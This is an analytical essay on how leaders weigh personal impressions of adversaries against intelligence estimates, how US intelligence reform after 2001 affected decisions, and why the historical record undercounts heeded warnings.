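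Jimmy Carter's advisers disagreed about Soviet intentions. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia fight Somalia in 1978, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, saw part of a larger design, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw opportunism. Carter sided with Vance until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Vance still thought the invasion was mainly defensive. But Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and believed they had reached an understanding. When Brezhnev claimed that the Afghan government had invited the troops, Carter felt insulted that he was expected to believe it. American agencies also disagreed about Soviet intentions, but the agencies that thought Soviet forces were stronger expected more aggression.

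Yarhi-Milo acknowledges that her theory cannot predict when a leader will change his mind. Expectations, personal theories and vividness could together explain almost any reaction after the fact. The British evidence about agencies is weak because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the Chiefs of Staff may have written about weapons simply as part of their job. She also does not try to judge who read the adversary correctly, which matters most for deciding whether leaders should have listened to their agencies.

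### Chamberlain and Hitler

Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Adolf Hitler three times in September 1938, when Hitler was demanding the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. After the first meeting, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had seen "hardness & ruthlessness" in Hitler's face, but also "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He told the cabinet that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler. Some ministers were sceptical because Hitler had broken earlier promises. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, concluded on 25 September that Hitler was dictating terms as though he had already won a war. At Munich a few days later, Chamberlain agreed to let Hitler take the Sudetenland.

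Yarhi-Milo finds that Britain's Chiefs of Staff shared Chamberlain's doubt that Germany wanted all of Czechoslovakia, so he did not overrule an accurate estimate at Munich. In April 1938 they had estimated that the German army would not be ready for war before January 1942. They also said Britain could not defend Czechoslovakia, which gave Chamberlain a reason to make concessions even if he distrusted Hitler.

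The clearest conflict between personal impressions and intelligence came that winter. Secret reports indicated that Hitler was considering an attack on the West, and most of the cabinet began to doubt that his aims were limited. Chamberlain preferred the judgement of Nevile Henderson, his ambassador in Berlin, who relied on Hitler's personal assurances. No attack on the West came that winter, so the reports had exaggerated the immediate danger, but they were right that Hitler wanted more than the Sudetenland. On 9 March 1939, six days before German troops occupied Prague, Henderson wrote that Hitler was as likely to keep his word as any other foreign statesman.

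Henderson had at least named something that would change his mind. In 1937 he wrote that he would not believe in German aggression against Britain unless Hitler abandoned the 1935 naval agreement. Hitler did so in April 1939, a month after taking Prague, so the test came too late to be useful.

Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had recognized by 1934 that Hitler meant to expand in eastern Europe. He relied on Germany's past actions, Hitler's writings, and German speeches and broadcasts. He also trusted his own feel for the country, and once said that he simply knew the Germans better than the armed services did. Like Chamberlain, he used words and intuition, but he drew on what Hitler told Germans, whereas Chamberlain drew on what Hitler told a British visitor who had something to give him.

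### Reagan and Gorbachev

Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983. He held four summits with Gorbachev between November 1985 and May 1988, and by the last one he was willing to say that the Cold War was over. He wrote that "a chemistry" between them produced something close to friendship, and he repeatedly cited his impressions of Gorbachev as evidence of Soviet intentions.

American intelligence agencies were much slower to change their view. According to Yarhi-Milo, they treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics throughout 1987 and 1988, and revised their estimates of Soviet aims only in mid-1989. Soviet forces were still modernizing, and the analysts overestimated their strength. In September 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, privately told George Shultz, the secretary of state, that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year. Shultz believed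 him, but the CIA did not foresee the withdrawal, which began the following spring.

Weapons were a poor guide to Gorbachev's intentions because armed forces change slowly. Missiles that entered service in 1987 usually resulted from decisions by his predecessors, so the modernization would have looked much the same whether he was sincere or not. The analysts were right that economic weakness was pushing him to seek better relations, but they wrongly assumed that he would use the respite to pursue the old goals.

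But Reagan came to trust Gorbachev only gradually. A month after their first summit, he still thought Gorbachev was committed to traditional Soviet aims, and he said in 1986 that he had no illusions. His view began to change in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted American terms for a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, and changed decisively in 1988 with the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and proposals for competitive elections. Reagan had also given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and noticed when some received exit permits. The timing suggests that personal trust did more to help Reagan believe the evidence of Gorbachev's actions than to replace it.

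Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until November 1987, saw the same concessions and never changed his mind. He had less contact with Soviet leaders than Reagan, which fits the idea that meetings matter. But he also began with harsher views and treated Gorbachev's belief in communism as the best guide to his intentions, so lack of contact may not be the reason.

### Kennedy and Khrushchev in Vienna

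A hostile meeting can mislead leaders too. Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna on 3 and 4 June 1961, less than two months after the failed Bay of Pigs landing. Khrushchev lectured him on communism and threatened to sign a treaty by December that would end Western access rights to Berlin. Immediately afterwards, Kennedy told the journalist James Reston that Khrushchev had "savaged" him, and that he himself must have seemed inexperienced and lacking in nerve.

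Kennedy may have been right about the impression he had made on Khrushchev. Fyodor Burlatsky, who had worked for Khrushchev, recalled in the 1980s that Khrushchev found Kennedy too intellectual and poorly prepared for decisions in a crisis. But by then the story of a weak young president was already familiar, and Khrushchev's own memoirs are more respectful of Kennedy.

Kennedy and Khrushchev each seem to have misjudged how the other would act. Khrushchev may have expected Kennedy to give way over Berlin, but in July Kennedy asked Congress for another $3.25 billion for defence and the power to call up reserves. Kennedy came home fearing that Khrushchev might fight over the city, but in October Khrushchev dropped his deadline. A leader at a summit also gives the other side information, and Kennedy could not control how Khrushchev interpreted it. Even Llewellyn Thompson, who had known Khrushchev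 longer, misread his aims in Berlin in 1962, though he understood what Khrushchev needed in order to retreat.

### The case for meeting in person

In *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018), Marcus Holmes argues that people can sense each other's specific intentions when they meet, because part of the brain simulates what another person is doing and feeling. In Holmes's account of Munich, as described in a review of the book by de Posch (2018), Chamberlain correctly sensed that Hitler was ruthless and would use force, but set the intuition aside because of his vanity and earlier beliefs. Many political scientists, however, see little value in face-to-face meetings between leaders because leaders lie and governments change, according to William & Mary's *Exploring face-to-face diplomacy*.

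Chamberlain's letter to his sister supports the first half of that account, since it shows he noticed Hitler's ruthlessness. But if Holmes credits intuition when leaders judge an adversary correctly and blames a personality flaw when they don't, no summit could prove him wrong. Leaders also cannot easily tell during a meeting whether they are sensing something real or seeing what they hope to see. Holmes's four main cases all ended in agreements, so they cannot show how often leaders are deceived.

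In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), Nicholas Wheeler argues that repeated meetings can create a bond in which leaders stop calculating the risk that the other will betray them, and that this lets them read peaceful signals accurately. For the bond to form, each must first accept that the other may be acting out of fear. In *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019), Janice Stein objects that his conditions are so hard to meet that only one of his three cases, Reagan and Gorbachev, produced both trust and an agreement. She adds that Egypt's Anwar Sadat and Israel's Menachem Begin disliked each other intensely, yet Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in 1977 convinced most senior Israelis that he wanted peace. Wheeler replies that the visit did not convince Begin, and that Egypt and Israel needed Carter's mediation to reach a treaty.

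Another of Wheeler's cases shows that even an accurate impression has limits. In February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, met Nawaz Sharif in Lahore, and Wheeler believes they came to trust each other's intentions. Within months Pakistani troops were fighting at Kargil. Vajpayee may well have read Sharif correctly, but he had not met the generals who planned the operation.

### How well people recognize lies

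Experiments give leaders little reason to think they can tell when someone is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined the results of studies covering more than 24,000 people. On average, people classified 54 per cent of statements correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognized 61 per cent of true statements as true, but they also believed 53 per cent of lies.

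Suppose a leader thinks there is an even chance that an adversary's assurance is sincere, meets him and comes away convinced. On those figures, the chance that it is sincere should rise only to

0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.53) ≈ 0.54.

Most of the people in these studies judged strangers briefly and had little at stake. A leader who talks to a rival for many hours might do better, but a rival who has survived in politics may be an unusually good liar.

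Meeting someone can also reduce the influence of better evidence about them. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson asked students to predict other students' grades. Each participant predicted the grades of two people, using background information such as past grades for both, but interviewed only one. The predictions were less accurate for the person they had interviewed. Some interviewees secretly answered at random, and their interviewers were just as confident in their impressions. A summit differs from a student interview because a leader can make and keep promises there, but the experiment shows that people can easily think a conversation is informative when it is not.

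### Putin and Kim

After meeting Vladimir Putin in June 2001, George W. Bush said he had looked him in the eye, got "a sense of his soul" and found him trustworthy. Robert Gates, then Bush's defence secretary, met Putin in 2007 and wrote in his memoirs that he had looked into Putin's eyes and, as he expected, seen a "stone-cold killer". Their opposite conclusions suggest that each man's expectations shaped what he saw, although by 2007 there was much more evidence against Putin.

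Donald Trump came closer to choosing an adversary's word over his agencies' findings. The agencies had concluded that Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election. Standing beside Putin in Helsinki in July 2018, Trump said that Putin had been "extremely strong and powerful in his denial" and that he saw no reason why Russia would have done it. The next day he said he had misspoken and accepted the agencies' conclusion. The meeting probably did not create his doubts, because he had expressed them for more than a year and the finding could make his election victory look less legitimate.

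A month before Helsinki, Trump met Kim Jong-un, the North Korean leader, in Singapore. He spoke afterwards of a "very special bond" and said he trusted Kim. Jervis and colleagues note that he also suspended military exercises with South Korea without consulting the Pentagon. In January 2019 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that North Korea was unlikely to give up all its nuclear weapons. A second summit failed the following month. When Kim tested a short-range missile in May, Trump wrote that Kim "does not want to break his promise to me".

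Coats was right about the weapons, but the meetings may still have reduced the danger for a time. Kim refrained from nuclear and long-range missile tests while the meetings continued, and the exercises were easy to resume. Wheeler and Holmes suggest that either leader may have been faking the friendship to get a better deal. Trump's public statements are not enough to show whether he believed what he said.

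### When a handshake should outweigh an estimate

An adviser can help a leader by asking what would happen if his impression of the adversary were wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a concession would bring 50 units of benefit if the adversary is sincere and do 100 units of harm if he is not. The concession is worth making only if the chance of sincerity is above 67 per cent. If inspections would expose cheating early and limit the harm to 10 units, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. A leader who puts the chance at 60 per cent should therefore accept a deal with inspections, even without a good impression of the adversary. He should refuse a deal without them even if a meeting convinces him that the adversary is sincere, because on Bond and DePaulo's figures the meeting raises the chance only to 63 per cent.

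Reagan's missile treaty resembled the second deal because it allowed American inspectors into Soviet missile sites. Chamberlain's agreement resembled the first because it gave Hitler the Sudetenland, which contained Czechoslovakia's border fortifications, and nobody could have recovered them without a war.

Bringing analysts and leaders together would not by itself resolve their disagreements. Mastro says Yarhi-Milo's work complicates Jost's theory, because leaders and officials can draw different conclusions from the same signals. Analysts may also defer too readily to a leader who has met the adversary. Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, recalled that when he and Carter disagreed about Brezhnev, he had to concede that Carter might understand Brezhnev better, since Turner had never met the Soviet leader.

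Turner's modesty was reasonable on some questions. A president who has spent hours with a rival may know what the rival is proud of or afraid of, while agencies that mostly count missiles may know little about either. But neither the president's impression nor the missile count shows whether the rival will keep a particular promise. Before the next meeting, analysts could suggest a small, visible concession that the president could request, as Reagan did with his lists of names, and agree with the president on what a refusal would mean.

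## Did American intelligence reform after 2001 lead to better decisions?

After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress reorganized American intelligence. The reforms offer a rough test of whether better intelligence leads to better decisions. If leaders had decided badly mainly because agencies didn't share information and analysts overstated weak evidence, fixing those faults should have improved their decisions. If motives and politics matter more, intelligence reports should have improved much more than decisions.

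### What the reforms were meant to fix

President George W. Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. Until then the director of the CIA had also coordinated the other intelligence agencies and advised the president, which the 9/11 Commission considered too many jobs for one person. The act gave the coordinating and advisory work to a new Director of National Intelligence, with a separate office (ODNI). In 2007 that office issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which set common rules for analysts.

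| Measure | Fault it addressed |
|---|---|
| Director of National Intelligence | Nobody could make the agencies work together |
| National Counterterrorism Center | The CIA and FBI held separate clues about the hijackers |
| Directive 203 | The Iraq estimate rested on weak sources that readers could not judge |
| Structured analytic methods | Analysts settled on one explanation too early |

All four measures were meant to make information more accurate, get it to leaders, or help them judge how far to believe it, but none of them governed what a president did next.

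The director of national intelligence had less power than the title suggests, because the Pentagon kept control of most intelligence spending. In *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023), the historian Sarah-Jane Corke traces a rivalry between the director and the head of the CIA that began with the first holders of the two posts and eased under their successors. It returned in 2009, when Dennis Blair, then the director, claimed the right to choose the senior American intelligence officer in each foreign capital. The CIA objected, and the White House sided with it.

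That December, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit, but the bomb did not go off properly and passengers overpowered him. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him five weeks earlier, and the counterterrorism centre and other agencies also had reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning an attack. President Barack Obama concluded that the agencies had collected enough intelligence to uncover the plot but had failed to put it together. Sharing between agencies had given analysts more clues, but also far more irrelevant reports.

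Under Directive 203, analysts must describe the quality of their sources in their reports, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and say when a judgement has changed. Since 2015 the directive has also defined terms of likelihood numerically, so that "likely" means a chance of 55 to 80 per cent. Analysts must keep likelihood apart from confidence, which reflects the strength of the evidence. For example, an analyst might see a 70 per cent chance that a general is planning a coup but have low confidence in that estimate because it depends on one untested informant. A second informant could change the estimate sharply, which gives the leader a reason to wait if delay would do little harm.

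### Whether the analysis improved

ODNI checks compliance by grading a random sample of reports each year. According to Riehle, two graders score each report from 0 to 3 on each standard and agree on a result, which a third grader reviews. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs a similar scheme, and its head of analysis said in 2010 that its reports were steadily improving. But the graders normally skip the standard on accurate judgements, because accuracy is hard to establish. Some critics also worry that tired graders will score reports mechanically, or that analysts will write to satisfy the standards instead of thinking creatively.

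There is no reliable figure for the agencies' accuracy before the reforms. In the 1950s the CIA tried to work out its estimators' "batting average" and found that many judgements were too vague to score or concerned events that were still unfolding. Many judgements were still vague after the reforms. An ODNI review released in 2016 classed 45 per cent of all judgements as unclear. It rated 87 per cent of the agencies' forecasts as accurate, but only 56 per cent of those from naval intelligence.

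The best evidence on forecasts of this kind is the Canadian study that Friedman cites, Mandel and Barnes's *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014). The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa, and outside experts judged what had happened. According to Riehle, 5 per cent of the time the analysts wrongly predicted that something would not happen, and 7 per cent of the time they wrongly predicted that it would, though only 80 per cent of the forecasts were clear enough to score. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. The forecasts were too cautious, especially on the questions that mattered most to policy.

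These results show that professional forecasts can be good, but not that the American reforms made them so. The Canadian analysts had also attached numbers to their judgements, which many American analysts do not. And a good general record can conceal poor performance on rare disasters. Suppose an analyst misses 5 per cent of the events that happen and wrongly predicts 7 per cent of those that don't. For a kind of attack that happens in one case out of a hundred, the chance that a prediction of attack is right is

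0.95 × 0.01 ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.07 × 0.99) ≈ 0.12.

Structured methods have done less well in tests. The best known is Richards Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested this in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). They gave 50 analysts a problem with a known correct answer. About half had just learned the method and were told to use it, and they were slightly less accurate than the others. The average error fell by 61 per cent when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaged them across analysts.

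The problem was artificial, and the method may still help by making an analyst's reasoning easier for colleagues to check. Training can also work. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training in probability improved volunteers' accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent in a forecasting tournament that American intelligence sponsored. Some of the reformers' aims were therefore achievable, but agencies adopted their most prominent method before anyone had shown that it worked.

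### Syria and Iran, 2007

Careful analysis helped to restrain President Bush in 2007. That spring Israel gave Washington photographs of a nuclear reactor in Syria and asked Bush to bomb it. American analysts had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they could not find the other facilities such a programme would need. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that he told Israel's prime minister he could not justify an attack without a firmer judgement. Israel destroyed the reactor itself that September. Four years after the invasion of Iraq, the analysts' statement of low confidence had helped to keep the United States from attacking Syria, although the reactor was probably meant for weapons.

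In an estimate completed in November, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped designing nuclear weapons in 2003. Two years earlier they had said, also with high confidence, that Iran was determined to build them. The White House published the main findings in December, and Bush wrote that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side".

Publishing the agencies' finding seems to have mattered more than the knowledge itself. Bush asked how he could explain attacking a country that, according to his own agencies, had no active weapons programme. In Rovner's model, leaders use the agencies' reputation to win over doubters, but in this case it helped the doubters.

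The estimate's effect on safety is harder to judge. A footnote excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment from the "programme", though this work continued and was arguably the harder part of making a bomb. Many readers missed the exclusion, and the estimate made it harder to win support for sanctions. Bush might have decided against a strike anyway, since he was fighting two wars and his defence secretary, Robert Gates, opposed a third.

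### The bin Laden raid, 2011

By early 2011 the CIA had followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and suspected that Osama bin Laden lived there, but nobody had a clear picture of him. According to Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012), the leader of the CIA's team put the chance at 95 per cent, several others at about 80, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, at 60. A separate team that officials had asked to challenge the case went as low as 40. Morell told Obama that the circumstantial evidence for Iraq's weapons had been stronger than the evidence that bin Laden was in the compound. He explained that the analysts all had the same information, but those who had lived through the Iraq failure were more cautious.

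Obama said the odds were really a flip of a coin. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) that he should have combined the estimates instead of treating disagreement as ignorance. The estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent average about 69 percent.

Whether the difference mattered depends on the stakes. To use invented figures, if finding bin Laden was worth 100 units and raiding the wrong house would do 40 units of harm, the raid would be worthwhile at any chance above 40 ÷ 140, or 29 per cent, that he was there. Every adviser's estimate was higher than that. If a mistaken raid would do 150 units of harm, perhaps by causing a fight with nuclear-armed Pakistan, the threshold would be 60 per cent, and the raid would be justified on the average estimate but not on Obama's 50 per cent.

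Obama approved the raid, which killed bin Laden, although Vice President Joe Biden had advised waiting. The challenge team had not changed Obama's decision, but his own doubts about what the troops would meet led to a change in the plan. He wanted them to be able to fight their way out, so commanders added helicopters, one of which replaced a helicopter that crashed at the compound. This was close to what the reformers wanted, because honest disagreement reached a president who was willing to hear it. The question of who lived in the house also had a definite answer, and Obama had not publicly committed to one.

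### Kabul, 2021

In April 2021 President Biden announced that the last American troops would leave Afghanistan. That month the intelligence agencies said in their annual threat assessment that the Afghan government would struggle to hold off the Taliban without foreign support. Senior generals later testified that they had favoured keeping about 2,500 troops there. Biden therefore had strategic warning, but he withdrew because he did not think holding off the Taliban was worth another stage of the war.

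President Biden did not have an accurate estimate of when the Afghan government would fall. In June 2021, according to press reports, analysts thought it might fall six to twelve months after the troops left. In the second week of August they shortened this to about 90 days. Kabul fell on 15 August. The hurried evacuation drew huge crowds to the airport, where a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans.

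Better intelligence sharing would probably not have corrected the forecast about the Afghan army. Riehle borrows Gregory Treverton's distinction between puzzles, which have an answer that somebody could find, and mysteries, which depend on choices people have not yet made. Unlike Bin Laden's address, which was a puzzle, the Afghan army's collapse was a mystery because each soldier's willingness to fight depended on whether he expected others to. Six months later, American analysts made the opposite mistake and underestimated Ukraine's resistance.

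A better decision was still possible with the information available. On 13 July about two dozen American embassy staff sent a cable warning of a rapid collapse and urging an evacuation by 1 August. But the Afghan president had asked Biden not to start a mass evacuation because it might destroy confidence in his government. An earlier evacuation might have saved lives at the airport, but it might also have brought on the collapse sooner.

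### Misdirected or unfinished?

Pillar, the former CIA officer who thinks intelligence rarely drives large decisions, subtitled his book *Iraq, 9/11, and Misguided Reform*. He argues that reorganizing the agencies after 2001 satisfied the public's demand for some kind of fix but did not address the main cause of bad policy, which lay with the policymakers. He would prefer to make the agencies more independent of them.

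Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks the agencies needed an overhaul and never had a thorough one. In *Spying Blind* (2007), she counts 23 missed chances to disrupt the September 2001 plot. She finds that the agencies had fully carried out only 35 of the 340 changes recommended by official and independent studies in the decade before the attacks. In her essay for Immerman and colleagues, she argues that the agencies' organizational weaknesses survived the reforms and that some grew worse. She wants a new agency devoted to publicly available information.

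Zegart's evidence is strongest on terrorism, where failing to connect two files can let an attack succeed. Pillar's argument better fits large choices such as the withdrawal from Afghanistan. The 2007 Iran estimate partly counts against his argument because analysis did narrow a president's options, though mainly through politics.

Stephen Marrin, another contributor to the 2023 collection, agrees with Pillar that better intelligence does not necessarily lead to better outcomes, but he wants analysts and policymakers to work more closely together. Pillar's remedy would better protect analysts from a hostile president, while Marrin's might work better with a curious one.

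### Dismissals and cuts, 2025 and 2026

The reforms created an office that could set standards for every intelligence agency, and a president who controlled that office could pressure them all. The office's director also controls the president's daily briefing. According to The Washington Times (2026), critics in both parties say this lets the director push analysts towards conclusions that suit the White House.

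In March 2025 President Donald Trump invoked a 1798 law to deport Venezuelans, claiming that Venezuela's government was directing a gang called Tren de Aragua. In April the National Intelligence Council, part of ODNI, concluded that the Venezuelan government was not coordinating the gang's operations, though FBI analysts partly disagreed. The *New York Times* reported emails in which Joe Kent, then acting chief of staff to the director, Tulsi Gabbard, asked for a rewrite so that nobody could use the document against her or the president. The council kept its main finding. In May Gabbard dismissed its acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office accused them of politicizing intelligence and called the dismissals a step against its "weaponization", as *International Business Times* reported.

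Kent's emails are the kind of documentary evidence of pressure that Rovner looks for first. They also show that the standards worked in one sense, since the analysts did not change their conclusion, but the standards could not protect the officials in charge.

That August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the head of the DIA, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a loss of confidence. Two months earlier the DIA had judged in a preliminary report that American bombing set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, contradicting Trump's claim to have obliterated it. The DIA had marked its judgement as low confidence, as the rules require, so the report could well have been wrong without being improper.

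Officials can also use the language of the standards to attack analysis. The CIA retracted 19 finished reports, on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, after its director said they were not objective. Lawfare says he offered no evidence for this.

ODNI's staff fell from about 2,000 in January 2025 to about 1,300 when Gabbard left in June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). Trump then made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, acting director. By late July the staff was little more than half its January 2025 level. The counterterrorism centre was not seriously cut, but about 20 people had left the National Intelligence Council or lost their posts there, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe.

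Supporters of the cuts can point to years of complaints that the office was bloated. A source told CBS News that the first people Pulte removed had no tasks or outdated ones (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, 2026). Most of those who left in the summer returned to their home agencies, so their expertise was not necessarily lost. But a critic of the cuts, quoted in Michigan Public's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026), thinks all the gains since 2001 are gone.

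That verdict is too strong for the period before June 2026. After the dismissals and the first large cuts, the council still told the White House that a war was unlikely to bring down Iran's government, and it was right. The president attacked anyway. Just Security cites reports that the White House left Gabbard out of critical decisions on Iran, although Trump asked for her view days before the attack. The council lost most of its people only afterwards, so the quality of its later work will be a better measure of the damage.

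In the summer of 2026, according to the essay *Estimating the estimators*, the administration still used the council's authority to argue that China had interfered in the 2020 election. The Associated Press found that the documents the administration released showed the opposite.

The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as permanent director in July by 51 votes to 47. Clayton, a former prosecutor and financial regulator, took office on 3 August and promised that nobody would use intelligence as a political weapon. Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, summarizes a *New York Times* report that Clayton wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies. Clayton closed a team that Gabbard had set up to declassify old files and cancelled a plan to turn the office of the official who oversees the president's daily briefing into a private dining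 room.

Clayton gave no detailed plan for the office at his confirmation hearing, and an official quoted by KRDO expects that rebuilding it after Trump will be very hard. Congress created Clayton's post partly because the head of the CIA had too many jobs, but he has since taken on two other jobs that leave him less time for the office. In October he took charge of AI policy at the White House (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), and in November he also became acting national cyber director (Isenstadt and Curi 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*).

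## What the historical record cannot show

Much of what historians know about Israel's failure to anticipate the attack of October 1973 comes from the Agranat Commission, which Israel set up to investigate it. Disasters lead to inquiries, memoirs and declassified files, but governments rarely investigate why nothing happened after a leader heeded a warning. A history based on famous disasters therefore probably exaggerates how often leaders ignore good information.

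### Why successes leave fewer traces

Intelligence agencies hide many of their successes to protect their sources. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) quotes Pillar's view that what the public knows about successes against terrorism "only scratches the surface". Michael Hayden, then head of the National Security Agency, told Congress much the same after September 2001. Both men had an interest in saying so, and outsiders could not check whether they were right.

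Other intelligence successes look like good policy. Riehle cites Libya's agreement to give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes, which the public saw as a triumph of diplomacy but which followed six months of intensive intelligence work.

Researchers' databases can make the problem worse. When Dahl wrote, the American government's public database of terrorist incidents left out failed and foiled attacks. The University of Maryland's database included failed attempts, but not plots that the authorities stopped before an attempt.

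An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion could be. Agencies give leaders 100 sound warnings. Leaders heed 70 of them and prevent the harm, and ignore the other 30. Only 5 of the 70 successes ever become known, but 25 of the 30 failures do. A historian who finds all 30 known cases will calculate that leaders heeded

5 ÷ (5 + 25) ≈ 17 per cent

of the warnings, when they really heeded 70 per cent. Studying more cases of the same kind would not help. With ten times as many warnings, the historian would find 50 heeded out of 300, which is still 17 per cent.

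To correct the figure, the historian would need to know how much more likely an ignored warning is to become public than a heeded one. In this example, an ignored warning is about 12 times as likely to become public. The table shows what a recorded 17 per cent would mean under other assumptions.

| Chance that an ignored warning becomes known, compared with a heeded one | True share of warnings heeded |
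|---|---|
| The same | 17% |
| Twice as high | 29% |
| 5 times as high | 50% |
| 12 times as high | About 70% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

Leaders who act on a warning can prevent the attack it predicted, as the Estonian commander Martin Herem pointed out to his intelligence chief. But outsiders can't distinguish such a warning from a false alarm, so an agency could claim almost any month without an attack as a success.

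The Polish crisis of December 1980 is a well-documented candidate. Solidarity, an independent trade union, had been challenging Poland's communist government since the summer. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the crisis, the CIA warned on 2 December that a Soviet military exercise could be cover for an invasion. The next day President Carter sent the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, a message on the hotline, and the White House publicly described the build-up of troops. On 4 December Colonel Ryszard Kuklinski, a CIA source on the Polish general staff, reported that 18 divisions would invade on 8 December. Carter's administration alerted its allies and issued another public warning on 7 December, and no invasion took place.

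On 19 December Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him that, according to a secret Soviet source, Moscow had postponed the invasion indefinitely. The source said the main reason was the Western publicity campaign, which had convinced the Kremlin that the West would impose massive sanctions. Historians rarely have such direct evidence that a warning worked, but Brzezinski had helped run the campaign and had reason to welcome the report.

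Records from the communist side suggest another reason. At a meeting in Moscow on 5 December, Poland's leader, Stanislaw Kania, said his government was preparing for martial law and the arrest of Solidarity's leaders. The other Warsaw Pact leaders agreed to let him try. Carter's first warning could have influenced them, but his second came too late for that meeting. A Czech journal article, *„O vstupu vojsk nemůže být řeč“* ("There can be no question of troops going in", 2012), argues that Soviet leaders had ruled out an invasion from the start because of their experience in Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan and their fear of Western sanctions. If that is right, Carter's warnings did not stop an invasion, though the fear of sanctions he was trying to strengthen may have mattered all along. *Deterrence through publicising*, an essay from Poland's state historical institute (IPN), calls the success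 of the campaign "impossible to prove without doubt".

The evidence is weaker that a partial call-up of Israeli reserves deterred an imminent attack by Egypt and Syria in the spring of 1973, although many people believe it did. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses minutes of Israeli government and army meetings to argue that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent, and finds that the army called up the reservists for an Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. The Washington Institute describes Israel's earlier mobilizations as false alarms, which may have made its leaders slower to act that October.

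There is even less evidence about a more recent case. ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* summarizes Bob Woodward's account of September 2022, when American intelligence raised its estimate of the chance of Russian nuclear use from 5 per cent to 10 and then to 50. President Biden had his national security adviser tell the Russians how the United States would respond, and he warned Putin directly. Russia did not use nuclear weapons. *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (Kühn, 2025) concludes that, without verifiable evidence, every major theory of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons can partly explain the outcome.

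Russia's restraint is weak evidence about whether the estimate was right. Imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that the risk without any American warning was 50 per cent or only 5. If the warnings had no effect, a peaceful outcome had a 50 per cent chance in the first case and a 95 per cent chance in the second. After seeing that outcome, this person should put the chance that the high estimate was right at

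0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.95) ≈ 34 per cent.

But if the warnings would have cut the risk from 50 per cent to 10, the first case had a 90 per cent chance of ending peacefully. The answer is then about 49 per cent, so the person has learned almost nothing. The more effective a warning is, the harder it is to tell afterwards whether anyone needed it.

### Counting the plots that failed

Dahl tried to fill the gap for terrorism in a 2011 study. He collected 176 plots against Americans, dating from 1987 to October 2010, that failed or never reached the point of an attack. Police, intelligence services or other outsiders stopped 128 of them. Another 15 failed during the attempt, the plotters called off nine, and Dahl could not establish what happened in the other 24.

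Of the 128 plots that outsiders stopped, 89 were domestic. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 66 of these. Wiretaps and internet monitoring helped stop 11, and interrogating detainees helped stop seven. In one case, a shop employee called the police after men planning to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey brought in a video of their weapons training to be copied onto a DVD. Dahl concludes that the authorities usually stop plots by obtaining precise, local information, and seldom because an analyst links scattered clues.

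Dahl's sample has its own bias, as he acknowledges, because it contains only plots that failed. If informants had also been present in three-quarters of the plots that succeeded, their presence would not explain why the others failed. He also had to rely on press reports, government statements and court records. These sources may exaggerate the role of informants, because a trial can reveal an informant's work while a wiretap may stay secret.

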